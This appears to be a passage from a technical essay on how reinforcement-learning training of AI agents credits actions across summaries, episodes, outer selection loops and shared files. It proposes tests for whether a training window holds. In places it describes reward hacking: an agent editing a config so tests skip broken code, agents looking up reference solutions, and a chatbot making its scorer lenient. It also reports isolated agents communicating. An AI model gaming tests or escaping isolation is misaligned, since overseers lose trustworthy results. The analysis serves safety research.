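Even when all the segments count, the advantage for a resumed attempt covers text from several versions of the model, as *APRIL* (2025) points out. If version 1 sets up a project and version 3 finishes it, the reward reflects how well the set-up suited version 3. A set-up that only a stronger model could use can then earn credit. The training method in *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026), which describes a model for scientific work, includes a correction for the difference between versions.

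### When a summary replaces the history

Long tasks also run into the limit on how much text a model can read at once. *Kimi K3* (2026) raises that limit to a million tokens, but a common alternative is to have the agent summarise its work and continue from the summary. Everything the agent does afterwards depends on what the summary includes, so a designer needs to know whether the summary gets credit for the outcome.

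Some systems give context management no credit for the task's outcome. *ARC* (2026) trains a separate context manager by imitation, independently of the agent that acts. If the manager drops the name of an important file and the task fails, no update to the manager reflects that failure. *ReSum* (2025) starts a new "episode" at each summary of a long attempt, but gives every episode an advantage based on the same final outcome. An early search therefore still gets credit for an answer that comes several summaries later, even though the word "episode" suggests a shorter window.

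*CompactionRL* (Li, Hou and colleagues, 2026) tested the difference directly on programming agents. When the context is nearly full, the agent writes a summary and continues with that summary and its last two turns, up to three times per task. Every segment receives the task's final score. One version trains on the summaries like any other text, while another excludes them with a loss mask. The table gives success rates in percent on software bugs from SWE-bench Verified and command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.0. All the agents used summaries during testing.

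| Model and training | SWE-bench Verified | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7-Flash, before this training | 50.5 | 13.5 |
| Summaries masked | 54.5 | 12.4 |
| Summaries credited | 56.0 | 20.2 |
| GLM-4.5-Air, before this training | 59.8 | 21.3 |
| Summaries masked | 64.5 | 21.7 |
| Summaries credited | 66.4 | 26.2 |

Crediting the summaries added less than 2 points on SWE-bench, which for the larger model is within the variation between test runs. The gains on Terminal-Bench were clearer, at 7.8 and 4.5 points. Credited summaries became longer and more detailed over training. Masked summaries became shorter, presumably because training on the agent's other text changed the weights that also produce the summaries.

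Dividing an attempt into segments creates a problem for GAE. If the code treats each segment separately and places the final reward at the end of each one, an action in the first segment appears to be much closer to the outcome than it was. Li and colleagues therefore multiply its advantage by

(γλ)^(number of trained tokens in later segments)

With γλ at 0.9999 and 20,000 later tokens, this factor is 0.14, so the uncorrected code would give the action about seven times as much credit. Removing the correction lowered the larger model's scores from 66.4 to 63.0 and from 26.2 to 22.5. The correction's designers acknowledge that it is approximate. It shrinks the whole advantage, including the part that comes from changes in the value estimate within the segment, which the full GAE formula would not shrink.

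The experiment also tested a version based on GRPO, which gave every segment of an attempt the same advantage. With the larger model, this version scored 61.8 and 21.3, well below the version with learned values. The result is evidence for step-level credit in long programming tasks, but it doesn't directly test Kimi k1.5's argument about useful mistakes, which concerned mathematical reasoning.

### Splitting a project into scored parts

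A designer can avoid very long delays by dividing a project into subtasks and scoring each one when it is done. Whether this shortens the scored window depends on how the scores are used.

Suppose an agent designs a database and then builds an application on it. If each subtask receives only its own score, training can favour a quick design that makes the application worse. The agent can also do well on the first subtask by leaving the difficult work for the second. Training can similarly favour guessing over asking a clarifying question.

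Adding a value estimate at the handover restores the missing credit, as it does at a time limit. Pardo and colleagues suggest a similar method, which ends an episode as soon as the agent enters a state whose value is already well known and uses that value in place of the remaining rewards. MONA instead deliberately keeps the window short and relies on an overseer's approval.

Scoring a project with a rubric, a list of separately marked criteria, doesn't necessarily divide the period over which actions share credit. If the marks are added into one total for the whole project, work on the database still gets credit for marks the application earns. *KLong* (2026) uses a language model and rubrics to reward agents on PaperBench, where the task is to reproduce a machine-learning paper. Performance rose during training, agents took more turns, and variants trained with longer horizons did better.

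### The case for long windows, and against

The main argument for long windows is that they produce more capable agents. Moonshot AI's research agent went from 8.6% to 26.9% on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert questions, almost entirely through reinforcement learning on the final outcome. Moonshot AI contrasts this training with hand-written workflows, which people have to revise whenever the model or the tools change.

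With long windows, designers also need fewer hand-made scores. Li and colleagues chose not to score summaries separately, because a designer's idea of a good summary may miss details the agent will need. The final score credits whatever helped the agent finish the task. Relying on it also avoids training the agent to write summaries that satisfy a grader but don't help finish the task.

The drawback is noise, which grows with the length of the task, as Schulman and colleagues explain. Suppose a particular choice raises the chance of success from 50% to 51%. For that difference to be twice its standard error, a developer would need about 20,000 attempts with the choice and 20,000 without it. Training can need fewer attempts if it pools similar choices through shared weights and uses value estimates, but *Contextual Credit Policy Optimization* (2026) still lists sparse, delayed rewards and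 unstable training among the open problems for agents.

A long window also means that training can reward more plans that the designer didn't intend. Suppose an agent changes a configuration file at step 20 so that the final tests, at step 400, skip the part of the program it can't fix. If training scored each step on its immediate result, the change would earn nothing. With one final score, the change earns the full reward, and so does every step that helped to hide it. A reviewer who reads the steps one at a time would have to recognise an ordinary-looking edit as the start of a plan. Unless the scorer examines how the agent got the result, this attempt gets the same score as one that fixed the program.

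Even a window that covers the whole task ends at the final score. An agent that can tell when scoring will happen has the same incentive as the hopping robot to ignore what happens afterwards, and may learn to deliver software that passes its tests but is hard to maintain.

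## How effects outside the window get rewarded anyway

If training stops at the final score, no update to an action depends directly on what happens afterwards. A later effect can still shape the model if it influences another comparison made during training, such as one between whole models or between attempts at the same task. A designer can also deliberately extend credit to later effects.

| Route | How the later effect comes back |
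|---|---|
| Outer loop | A selection step above the gradient updates compares models whose results include effects of what they did earlier. |
| Correlation | The algorithm credits an action for good situations that tend to accompany it. |
| Memory across episodes | The code adds up rewards over several episodes, and the agent remembers the earlier ones. |
| Shared baseline | One attempt changes the score of another attempt that it is compared with. |
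| Learning-aware update | The update includes an action's effect on how another agent learns. |

### Two tests of a short window

The clearest evidence on outer loops comes from two tests that Krueger and colleagues built. In both, a learner can give up some performance now to make the next step easier, and it passes if it ignores that opportunity.

In the supervised test, a model predicts two numbers at every step and receives no input. Both targets have a mean of zero, so the best prediction for the current step is always (0, 0). The second target has a variance of 1. The first has a variance of σ², or zero if the model's previous prediction for the second target was above 0.5. Predicting just over 0.5 for the second target raises the expected squared error by 0.25 on the current step and lowers it by σ² on the next. If σ² is 1, the reduction is four times as large as the increase.

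In the reinforcement-learning test, an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. It can't observe that move, and it earns:

| Previous move | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 1/2 | 0 |

Defecting always earns 1/2 more on the current step but lowers the next reward by 1. Cooperating on every step earns 0 per step, and defecting on every step earns −1/2 per step. The agent learned by REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method, with a discount factor of 0, so each update used only the current reward.

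Ordinary gradient descent passed the first test and REINFORCE passed the second. Both almost never sacrificed current performance for the next step.

### Adding an outer loop

Krueger and colleagues then trained the same learners with population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel. After a set number of steps, called the interval, it replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%, including their weights, and randomly changes settings such as the learning rate. The loss and the rewards stayed the same, but many learners now failed both tests.

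Failures were more common with large populations and short intervals. A large population is more likely to contain an unusually far-sighted learner, which the outer loop then copies. A short interval gives the outer loop more chances to copy that learner before gradient updates train the behaviour away. In the game, with populations of 10, 100 and 1,000, cooperation took hold only when the population was large enough and the interval short enough.

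One explanation is that the outer loop evaluates learners over a longer period than the gradient updates do. To test this, Krueger and colleagues replaced population-based training with a second REINFORCE learner that maximized the total reward over each interval. As expected, cooperation appeared only when the interval was longer than one step, because the benefit of cooperating arrives one step later.

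Population-based training, however, produced cooperation even with an interval of one step, and it evaluated each learner only on its reward at the last step of the interval. Krueger and colleagues suggest that it also exploits the correlation between a learner's current and previous actions. A learner that cooperates now probably cooperated on the previous step too, which tends to raise its current reward.

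They illustrate this with five learners and no gradient updates. All five cooperate until learner 1 switches to defecting. After every step, the outer loop replaces the worst learner with a copy of the best. The table shows each step until the population stops changing.

| Step | Learner 1 | Learner 2 | Learners 3–5 | Outer loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Defects: 1/2 | Cooperates: 0 | Cooperate: 0 | Copies 1 over 2 |
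| 2 | Defects: −1/2 | Defects: 1/2 | Cooperate: 0 | Copies 2 over 1 (no change) |
| 3 | Defects: −1/2 | Defects: −1/2 | Cooperate: 0 | Copies 3 over 1 |
| 4 | Cooperates: −1 | Defects: −1/2 | Cooperate: 0 | Copies 3 over 1 (no change) |
| 5 | Cooperates: 0 | Defects: −1/2 | Cooperate: 0 | Copies 3 over 2 |
| 6 | Cooperates: 0 | Cooperates: −1 | Cooperate: 0 | Copies 3 over 2 (no change) |

From step 7 on, all five learners cooperated and earned 0. Defection spread to one other learner while defection still benefited from earlier cooperation, then died out once both defectors faced the consequences of their own previous moves. Although the outer loop never used more than a single reward, it selected for cooperation because each learner stayed in a situation it had helped to create.

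### Context swapping

Krueger and colleagues' remedy is context swapping, which moves the learners through parallel copies of the environment in a fixed rotation, usually at every step. If there are more learners than steps between selections, no learner returns to the same copy within that interval. A learner that cooperates still loses 1/2, but the benefit of 1 goes to the next learner to arrive in that copy. That learner is a competitor, so cooperating under context swapping lowers the cooperator's rank.

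With context swapping, the results of both tests were close to those without an outer loop. It worked least well with small populations and short intervals. With ten learners and an interval of one step, agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time. The method also assumes that the copies of the environment don't affect one another.

### A simulated recommender

A third experiment used a toy news recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. At each step, the simulation drew a user, the recommender put one type of article at the top, and the user clicked on an article. The recommender learned to predict the click from the user's type.

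The articles a recommender shows change who its future users are and what interests them. When a user sees an article, interest in its topic rises among users of the same type. Users of that type also become more or less likely to return, depending on how much the top article interests them. A recommender can therefore raise its accuracy by driving away users who are hard to predict or by making users' tastes more predictable.

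Krueger and colleagues ran 20 trials with 20 recommenders each, with and without population-based training that selected for accuracy every ten steps. This outer loop raised accuracy faster. It also made users' interests drift faster and further, and the mix of users change faster. After a few hundred steps, typically only one type of user was left.

Tastes and the user mix shifted even without an outer loop, because the simulation makes users respond to whatever they see. The outer loop's effect therefore has to be judged by comparing recommenders of equal accuracy. Recommenders with the outer loop caused less shift than ordinary ones below 60% accuracy and more above it, which suggests that only fairly good recommenders could exploit the incentive. The pattern held as long as the initial mix of users was roughly even and loyalty changed faster than interests.

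Context swapping had little effect here on the shift under population-based training, and without the outer loop it mainly made learning worse. Krueger and colleagues think it doesn't suit this environment because the groups of users become less alike over time, so the best recommendations for one group can be wrong for the next. The same problem would arise in a product where each copy of a model builds up its own users or projects.

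### Choosing checkpoints and releases

Most language-model developers run outer loops too, although they don't replace a fifth of their models every few steps. They choose among checkpoints, which are saved versions of a model, and they try different settings and keep what works.

Carlsmith, in *Two concepts of an "episode"*, gives a deliberately unrealistic example in which 1,000 agents each play 100 games of StarCraft, learning as they go, and the developer keeps the agent that does best in the last game. If an agent could sacrifice early games to do better in the last one, this would create some selection pressure to do so. He also counts researchers' trial and error with learning algorithms as an outer loop, along with the tendency of models that spread well to become more common. He considers these forms of selection weak enough, compared with gradient descent, to ignore when estimating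 how likely training is to produce a schemer.

A rough calculation supports him. Picking one of n candidates supplies at most log₂ n bits of selection, which is 3 bits for eight checkpoints and about 10 for Carlsmith's 1,000 agents. A single choice among eight checkpoints can find a trait that one of them already has, but it can't build an elaborate strategy that none of them has. Krueger and colleagues' results also support him, since a single choice among a few checkpoints resembles a small population with a very long interval between selections.

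But Carlsmith's question is about long-term goals and scheming, and a product can have simpler problems. Suppose the developer of the wine chatbot saves eight checkpoints, which end between 2% and 10% of their replies with a teaser. The developer tests them in a month-long trial and releases the one that the most users come back to. If teasers bring people back, this choice favours checkpoints that use them often, although no gradient update rewarded a return visit. If the developer repeats the trial for every release and starts each training run from the last winner, the selection accumulates.

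What gets rewarded depends on how a checkpoint is tested as well as how it is scored. A checkpoint that answers a fixed set of new prompts gains nothing from habits it has encouraged in past users. But if it answers the same users for a month and the developer scores only the last day, the score can reflect the effects of what it did on earlier days. Population-based training favored cooperation in the same way, because the one-step reward reflected earlier cooperation.

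### When good situations accompany an action

Training can also reward later effects through correlation, without an outer loop. Krueger and colleagues had a Q-learning agent with a discount factor of 0 play the prisoner's dilemma. The agent kept separate averages of the rewards it had received after cooperating and after defecting. It took the action with the higher average 90% of the time and a random action otherwise.

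If the agent's previous move were equally likely to be cooperation or defection, the average reward would be −1/2 for cooperating and 0 for defecting, so the agent would defect. But an agent that usually cooperates mostly gets 0 for cooperating, because it usually cooperated on its previous move too, while an agent that usually defects mostly gets −1/2 for defecting. The main paper shows five runs, and in three of them the agent kept cooperating 80–90% of the time.

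The habit of cooperating can persist despite an occasional defection. When a cooperating agent tries defecting, it earns 1/2, which can raise its average reward for defecting above its average for cooperating. The agent then switches to defecting and earns −1/2 each time, until its average for defecting falls below its average for cooperating and it goes back to cooperating.

The averages in the cooperating runs both hovered around −0.07, which is enough to work out how often such an agent cooperates. Let c be the share of steps on which it cooperates, d the share on which it defects, and k the share on which it cooperates right after defecting. Over a long run, it switches in the other direction equally often. The averages are then

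cooperating: −k/c

defecting: k/d − 1/2

Setting both to −0.07 gives c = 0.86, in the middle of the observed range.

The effect was fragile, however. Over 30 runs, ten agents learned to cooperate most of the time, and these runs began with a cooperative first state and one artificial memory of defecting for −1/2. Without this special start, every agent learned to defect. Carlsmith also thinks a low initial value for defecting helps cooperation get started. Once established, cooperation persisted in runs of 50,000 steps. Context swapping prevented cooperation in every run.

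Policy gradients avoid this problem if the current model produced all the data, because rewards from earlier causes then cancel out on average. Mixing in old data can bring the correlation back. In Carlsmith's version of the game, a model that cooperates half the time gets an average push of −0.25, towards defection. Now suppose half the data comes from an older version that cooperated 90% of the time and half from one that cooperated 10% of the time. If the code treats all the data as if the current model had produced it, the average push becomes +1.35, towards cooperation.

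The sign changes because the data contains many cooperative moves from a period when rewards were high. The standard correction multiplies each term by the current model's probability of the action divided by the older version's probability of the same action. Here, it restores the push to −0.25. A developer who reuses old attempts, or lets long ones continue across updates, should check that the code makes this correction.

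### Memory across episodes

In meta-reinforcement learning, the window extends past the episode by design. An agent plays several episodes in the same unfamiliar environment, such as a new maze, and remembers the earlier ones. As Norman and Clune (2023), in *First-Explore, then Exploit*, describe it, one common form of this training maximizes the total

G(τ₁) + G(τ₂) + … + G(τₙ)

where G(τᵢ) is the return of episode i. A wrong turn in the first episode can then earn credit for what it reveals, if the agent uses that information later.

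A chatbot with memory could be trained the same way. Suppose the teaser about tomorrow's stain lowers today's score by 0.05 but makes an extra 10% of users return for a conversation that scores 0.8. If the code adds up the scores from each user's conversations, the teaser raises the average total by 0.03 (10% of 0.8, minus 0.05), so training rewards it.

An agent may not learn to use credit across episodes even when training provides it. Norman and Clune tested a slot-machine problem in which the first arm always yields more than the average arm but less than the best one. A good player gives up the safe reward for a while to look for a better arm. An untrained agent can't yet make reliable use of what it finds, so exploring lowers its total reward and it learns to stop. RL², an established method that maximizes total reward, averaged 56.1, while Thompson sampling, a standard strategy, averaged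 123.3.

Norman and Clune's method scored 127.7. It trains one policy to explore and another to collect rewards, and credits the exploring policy for how well the other one does next. Established methods also did badly in two maze-like tasks, however long they trained. So a designer who sees no far-sighted behaviour can't conclude that the window is short.

In *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*, Rentschler and Roberts (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter language model on slot machines and on small grid worlds with holes to avoid. Each environment lasted for a random number of episodes, 30 on average, and a separate discount factor controlled credit from one episode to the next. The table shows the effect of removing each ingredient, on a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is play with full knowledge of the environment.

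| Training | Slot machines | Grid world |
|---|---|---|
| Full version | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| New environment after every episode | 0.04 | −0.05 |
| Very short memory | −0.05 | 0.00 |
| No credit across episodes | No appreciable drop | 0.41 |

Exploration needed memory and an environment that stayed the same for a while. In the grid world it also benefited from credit across episodes, but with slot machines the agent explored just as well without that credit. Rentschler and Roberts suggest, but haven't proved, that the model's value estimates vary with the details of its history in a way that resembles random draws, so it tries machines with uncertain payoffs. If they are right, the agent's early choices help later episodes even though training rewards only the current one.

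### Shared files and sibling attempts

Files can carry effects between episodes too. Suppose coding agents fix one bug per episode in a codebase that the developer never resets. An agent that writes a helper script makes later bugs easier to fix. This alone earns the agent no credit, as with any effect on how later episodes start. But the agent can earn credit if the training code adds a value estimate of the codebase at the cut-off, or if an outer loop keeps the agents with the best codebases.

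Within a group of attempts, shared files let an attempt change its own baseline by changing its siblings' scores. Without the division by the standard deviation, attempt i's advantage is

Aᵢ = rᵢ − (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_G)/G

where G is the number of attempts. Raising another attempt's reward by 1 raises the average by 1/G and therefore lowers Aᵢ by 1/G. In a group of four, helping a sibling gain 1 costs an attempt 0.25 of its own advantage. Raising its own reward by 1 adds only 0.75, because its reward also counts in the average.

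An attempt that makes a sibling lose 1, for example by deleting a file that the sibling needs, gains 0.25. Training reinforces an action that adds b to one sibling's reward only if the action also adds more than b/3 to the helper's own reward. If the action adds b to the reward of each of its three siblings, it has to add more than b to the helper's.

Dividing by the standard deviation complicates this. In the earlier group of wine replies, with scores of 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, suppose the best reply could raise the worst one's score to 0.3. The best reply's lead over the average would shrink from 0.3 to 0.275, but the spread of the scores would shrink proportionally more, so its advantage after the division would rise from 1.34 to 1.43. The original GRPO formula would therefore reward the help, while the version without the division would penalize it.

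These incentives disappear if the attempts are actually isolated, but a designer shouldn't assume they are. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (METR, August 2026), Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt found that about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated with one another, though this was during an evaluation, not training. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI also reports rare cases during training, which it believes began as generalization from training on multi-agent tasks.

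If attempts can communicate during training, whether the update rewards communication depends on who benefits. An agent that asks for help and gets an answer before its attempt ends can earn credit for asking, because the answer raises its own score. An agent that helps another attempt at the same task lowers its own advantage under a plain group baseline, because the help raises the group's average score. If it helps an agent working on a different task, its advantage doesn't change, because the two attempts belong to different groups.

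### Credit for changing another learner

Some methods deliberately reward an agent for how it changes another agent's learning. The best known is LOLA (learning with opponent-learning awareness). When two agents train together, each one's behaviour affects the other's next update. Ordinary training treats the other agent's weights as fixed, which amounts to a stop-gradient. LOLA removes this stop-gradient by differentiating through the other agent's update.

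Suppose agent B helps agent A with probability y, and A returns the favour with probability x whenever B has helped. Receiving help is worth 10, and an agent that doesn't give help earns 1. The average rewards are

A's reward = 10y + 1 − xy

B's reward = 10xy + 1 − y

If x and y are both 0.5, the slope of A's reward in x with y held fixed is −y, or −0.5. Ordinary training therefore makes A return fewer favours.

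But B is learning too. Its update changes y by η(10x − 1), where η is its learning rate. Raising x therefore raises the next y at a rate of 10η, which is 0.1 if η is 0.01. Each unit of y is worth 10 − x, or 9.5, to A. LOLA adds the product of the two to the ordinary slope:

−0.5 + 9.5 × 0.1 = +0.45

The sign has changed, and training now makes A return more favours because doing so teaches B to help.

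The same calculation can reward influence that a developer doesn't want. Suppose a developer trains a chatbot and its scorer together, and differentiates the chatbot's expected reward through the scorer's next update. Training could then reward the chatbot for replies that make the scorer more lenient, an effect that the chatbot's usual update doesn't account for.

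## Testing whether the boundary holds

Training code can differ from the formula its designer intended, and effects can cross a boundary by routes that the formula doesn't show. A developer can check for both problems with four tests. The quickest takes a few minutes and requires no training, while the longest requires keeping records for as long as the model is in development.

### Change a later reward and recompute the update

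The first test uses one saved batch of training data. The developer picks an action and computes its part of the update, then changes a reward (say from 0 to 1) that should lie outside the action's scored window and computes that part again. Everything else stays fixed, including the text and any random numbers. If the window ends where the developer thinks it does, the two results are identical.

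The later action's own update should change, so the developer has to compare only the terms for the action under test. The developer should compare them before any step that limits the overall size of the gradient, because a larger term for one action can shrink all the others. As a control, the developer can change a reward inside the window. If the terms for the action under test still don't change, the test isn't working.

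Froger, Bettini and colleagues (2026), in *No Reset*, describe training code that would give a surprising result. They trained a language-model agent on six tasks in a row in one session, so that its conversation and files carried over. The reward for each task except the last was

β × own score + (1 − β) × average score of the later tasks

with β at 0.85. For comparison, they trained another version with β at 1, to remove credit for later tasks. But both versions subtract a single baseline, which averages the rewards for all six tasks over eight attempts. Later scores enter that baseline, so changing one would move the first task's update even with β at 1.

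Suppose all tasks use the same number of tokens, and something the agent does in the first task raises each of its five later scores by 0.1. With β at 1, the first task's reward stays the same and the baseline rises by 0.010, so the advantage falls by 0.010. With β at 0.85, the reward rises by 0.015 and the baseline by 0.011, so the advantage rises by 0.004. Setting β to 1 is meant to ignore later tasks, but it slightly discourages the agent from helping them. Setting β to 0.85 gives the agent less than a third of the intended 0.015 credit.

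If the code uses a value estimate, a changed reward affects the update only after the estimate has learned from it, so the developer should refit the estimate to the changed rewards, with the model held fixed, and compute the update again. The developer can also look for a second discount factor. *MAGE* (2026), which trains agents to improve over repeated attempts, computes an action's return as a sum within the episode plus a sum over later episodes, each with its own discount factor. Setting the within-episode factor to 0 would leave the sum over later episodes in place.

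Passing the test shows that the calculation doesn't carry the later reward back to the action. It doesn't rule out a link between the two through a rater's forecast inside the window, a correlation in the data or a choice among finished models.

### Plant an investment

The second test trains a model in an environment where an action slightly lowers reward now and raises it after the boundary. For a coding agent, this could be a command that lowers the current task's score by 0.05 and writes a map of the code that raises the next task's score by 0.3. In a control environment, the command lowers the current score by the same amount, but the map disappears before the next task. Krueger and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma is a test of this kind.

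If models use the command more in the first environment than in the control, something in the training rewards the later gain, though the test doesn't show what. If they use it equally rarely in both, the boundary passes, provided the models could have learned to use the command for a later gain. To check that, the developer trains a third group with credit for the next task switched on. *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (2025) describes a suitable set-up, in which a discount factor controls credit from one episode to the next. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Self-Reflection for Agentic Search* (2026) describes a stricter option, which sets the reward of chosen early episodes to zero so that only later rewards affect the update. If the third group doesn't learn to use the command for a later gain either, the first group's pass isn't evidence that the boundary holds.

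The most likely reason is too little exploration. If the model tries the command in one episode out of 10,000, a run of 12,800 episodes would contain about one example on average, and more than a quarter of such runs would contain none. One remedy is to fine-tune the model beforehand until it uses the command about half the time. Training should then make the command less common if the next task earns no credit, and more common if it does. Rentschler and Roberts avoided the problem by training on randomly chosen actions.

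The investment may also yield less than the designer intended, because the agent may not use what it inherits. In *When Does Memory Help?*, Mishra and Mishra (2026) tested agents on tasks that depend on a fact from an earlier episode. On the hardest tasks, one memory system retrieved the correct value 55 times, but the agent acted on it only 30 times. At that rate, an intended gain of 0.3 would shrink to about 0.16.

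Two of their safeguards are worth copying. First, a script checks that the later task doesn't reveal the fact. With this check in place, agents without memory solved none of the dependent tasks. Second, the scorer counts a success only if it happens during the later episode. In early trials, some agents issued a refund as soon as they heard about it, so the later episode counted as a success before the agent had done anything in it.

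The control environment matters because a language model may leave helpful notes simply because people do. For the same reason, prompting a finished model to play the game shows its habits rather than what its training rewards.

Better performance on later tasks isn't good evidence of credit either. Froger and colleagues trained copies of a 30-billion-parameter model on the same 9,600 tasks and tested them in long sessions without resets. The results columns show success rates in percent, the first two on simulated smartphone tasks and the third on software issues.

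| Training | Search tasks | Execution tasks | Software issues |
|---|---|---|---|
| One task, fresh session | 87.9 | 82.1 | 24.4 |
| One task, after a long earlier session | 92.1 | 85.1 | 41.3 |
| Six tasks after a long session, β = 1 | 90.1 | 84.6 | 39.1 |
| Six tasks after a long session, β = 0.85 | 92.5 | 86.3 | 42.0 |

The training in the second row had no later task that could give credit, but it still raised success on software issues by 17 points over the first row. Most of the improvement therefore came from practice at working with a long history. A developer who wants to test for credit from later tasks should count how often the model makes the investment and also measure how well it does afterwards.

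### Swap what one episode leaves for the next

The third test breaks the link between episodes. The developer retrains the model, starting each task with the files left by a different, randomly chosen episode. The inherited files are as useful as before on average, but an agent no longer benefits from its own earlier work. If investment becomes rarer, the link was rewarding it. If nothing changes, either the link wasn't rewarding it or another link remains.

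Some links between episodes are easy to overlook. *Belayer* (2026), which describes a system for recovering agent training after a crash, excludes set-ups where agents can write to folders on the host machine or to remote services. Swapping a notes file would leave both links in place. METR and Redwood Research found when they investigated OpenAI's agents that separate sandboxes do not guarantee isolation.

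The developer also has to swap files between the right episodes. Any two episodes will do for testing the gradient updates, but testing an outer loop that compares checkpoints requires swapping files between competing checkpoints, as in context swapping. If files move only between episodes of the same checkpoint, a checkpoint that writes good notes still receives good notes.

Swapping the saved files of a trained agent takes less compute, but it tests something different, namely whether what the agent writes affects its score. Luo, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agent Memory Post-training*, trained agents that save their work to files before their context is cleared. Blanking the files when the context was first cleared lowered average success by 14.1 percentage points, and replacing them with files from another task lowered it by 11.5. Both drops show that the agents rely on what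 they saved.

To test whether credit along that path matters, Luo and colleagues repeated the training but left the responses that handled memory files out of the model's update. Average success dropped from 54.4% to 21.1%, not far above the untrained model's 17.4%. These links were all within one episode, where the designers wanted credit to pass, but the same two experiments would work for files that persist between episodes.

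### Record every choice between models

The fourth test is to log every selection made above the level of gradient updates. Each entry lists the candidates, the measure used to compare them, whether files or users carried over between test tasks, and whether the winner became the starting point for more training. The log should also include informal choices, such as dropping a run because its transcripts looked odd.

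The record passes if no measure in it depends on effects that outlast an episode. If it fails, selection could favour such effects. To find out whether it does, the developer can repeat the planted investment with the selection step included. Leaving that step out is a common error that can hide a failure, since Krueger and colleagues' learners passed without an outer selection loop but often failed with one.

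Other differences from production can hide a problem in the same way. Froger and colleagues ran a pilot evaluation in a misconfigured environment. Their agents learned during early tasks to look up the reference solutions, and by the third task they solved everything. The exploit never appeared when each task started in a fresh session.

### Count training runs, not samples

Samples from the same model aren't independent evidence about how it was trained. *Computation, Not Memory* (2026), a study of how agents keep track of changing files, resamples whole episodes to calculate its margins of error, because commands within an episode depend on one another. That works for questions about a finished model, but when the question is what a training method rewards, each training run counts as one sample.

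If a leak shows up in 60% of runs, as in Krueger and colleagues' main Q-learning experiment, a single run has a 40% chance of missing it, and five runs have about a 1% chance of all missing it. If it shows up in 20% of runs, the chance that five runs all miss it is about a third.

Comparing two groups also takes several runs. With three runs in each, luck alone has a 1 in 20 chance of making every run in the first group score higher than every run in the second. With five in each, the chance is 1 in 252.

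Froger and colleagues' comparison of β values shows how hard this is at full scale. Credit for later tasks added between 1.7 and 2.9 points, but the margins of error overlap and cover only variation between test sequences, not between training runs. Froger and colleagues call this limited evidence. Each run took about 25,000 GPU-hours, so a developer who needs five runs per group will usually have to use a smaller model and a simpler environment.

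### An audit of a coding agent

Suppose a company trains a coding agent to fix bugs. The details and results here are invented. Each task is split into three contexts, and the agent carries information from one to the next in a notes file. Hidden tests then score the attempt from 0 to 1. The agent makes eight attempts at each task, and an attempt's advantage is its score minus the average of the eight scores. Every token the agent writes in the attempt's three contexts gets that advantage.

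The code resets the repository after every task but keeps the notes file from one randomly chosen attempt. All eight attempts at the next task in that repository start with this file. The attempts run in separate containers, but they share a cache of downloaded packages, which the code empties after each task.

Each week the company compares seven nightly checkpoints on a benchmark and continues training from the best. The benchmark consists of sequences of ten tasks, and the notes file persists within each sequence. Tasks that take over an hour count as failures, although training has no time limit.

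The team first changes the next task's score in a saved batch. This changes the size of the current task's update, but not its direction, because the code divides every advantage in the batch by a common standard deviation. The team removes the division, and the test passes.

Next, the team plants the command that carries a penalty of 0.05 and raises the next task's score by 0.3. It uses a smaller model, fine-tuned to run the command on half of its tasks, and trains it five times in each condition. The table shows how often the model uses the command at the end of training, giving the average and range over the five runs.

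| Training | Next task gains | Control without the gain | Next task's score added to the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient updates only | 4% (2–6%) | 4% (2–7%) | 92% (88–96%) |
| With the weekly choice | 13% (9–18%) | 5% (3–7%) | – |
| With the weekly choice and notes swapped between checkpoints | 4% (2–7%) | – | – |

The high figure in the last column shows that the model can learn to invest, so the 4% for gradient updates alone is a real pass. The weekly choice makes the command more common, and swapping notes between checkpoints removes the difference. This happens because a checkpoint that always uses the command loses 0.05 on every benchmark task but gains 0.3 on nine of the ten, so its average score is 0.22 higher than that of a checkpoint that never does. The gradient updates keep making the habit less common, and the weekly choice partly offsets them.

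The team's log covers twelve weekly choices among seven checkpoints. Each choice supplies at most 2.8 bits of selection, for a total of at most 34 bits. The log also shows that in week four an engineer tested three versions of the note-writing instructions on the same benchmark and kept the one that scored highest, which nobody had thought of as selection.

The team can now classify the effects it cares about. The weekly choice also favours most things that raise the score within a task, so the table lists an effect under the outer loop only if the gradient gives it no credit.

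| Effect of the agent's behaviour | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A note from the first context helps in the third | Credited by the gradient | All three contexts get the advantage from the final score. |
| Checking an inherited note prevents a mistake | Credited by the gradient | The check raises the current task's score. |
| A package added to the shared cache helps another attempt at the same task | Credited by the gradient, negatively | The other attempt's higher score raises the baseline. |
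| A note helps with the next task | Selected by the outer loop | The next score is outside the window, but the benchmark keeps notes between tasks. |
| A wrong assumption in a note spoils the next task | Selected against by the outer loop | The mistake lowers the checkpoint's benchmark score later in the sequence. |
| The agent finishes within an hour | Selected by the outer loop | Only the benchmark has a time limit. |
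| The code is easy to maintain a year later | Credited by neither | The code resets the repository, and no score measures maintenance. |
| The final message helps a colleague understand the change | Credited by neither | The hidden tests don't read the message, and nobody else scores it. |

Froger and colleagues' tests produced a real example of the fifth row. One agent wrote a script that stopped after fetching 130 contacts, and the script was reused in later tasks without a check for more. Across three models, runs that used scripts with a fixed limit succeeded 77.2% of the time, compared with 86.7% for runs whose scripts checked that they had every record. The comparison is observational, so the tasks may also have differed in difficulty.

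The classification depends on details that are easy to change. If the benchmark started every task with an empty notes file, neither the gradient nor the outer loop would respond to a note's effect on the next task.

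## What can be concluded about effects that training never credits

In the coding-agent audit, neither the gradient nor the weekly choice credited the agent for writing code that is easy to maintain a year later. The team can conclude that training doesn't directly favour maintainable code. Training also doesn't teach the agent to avoid harming maintenance, because no update depends on that harm. The team can't fully determine from the update rule alone whether the finished agent will care about what happens after it is scored.

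### What follows from the update rule

Suppose a model shows some behaviour with probability p, and a single weight controls p as in the cooperation game. The average policy-gradient push on that weight is

average push = p(1 − p) × (average score with the behaviour − average score without it)

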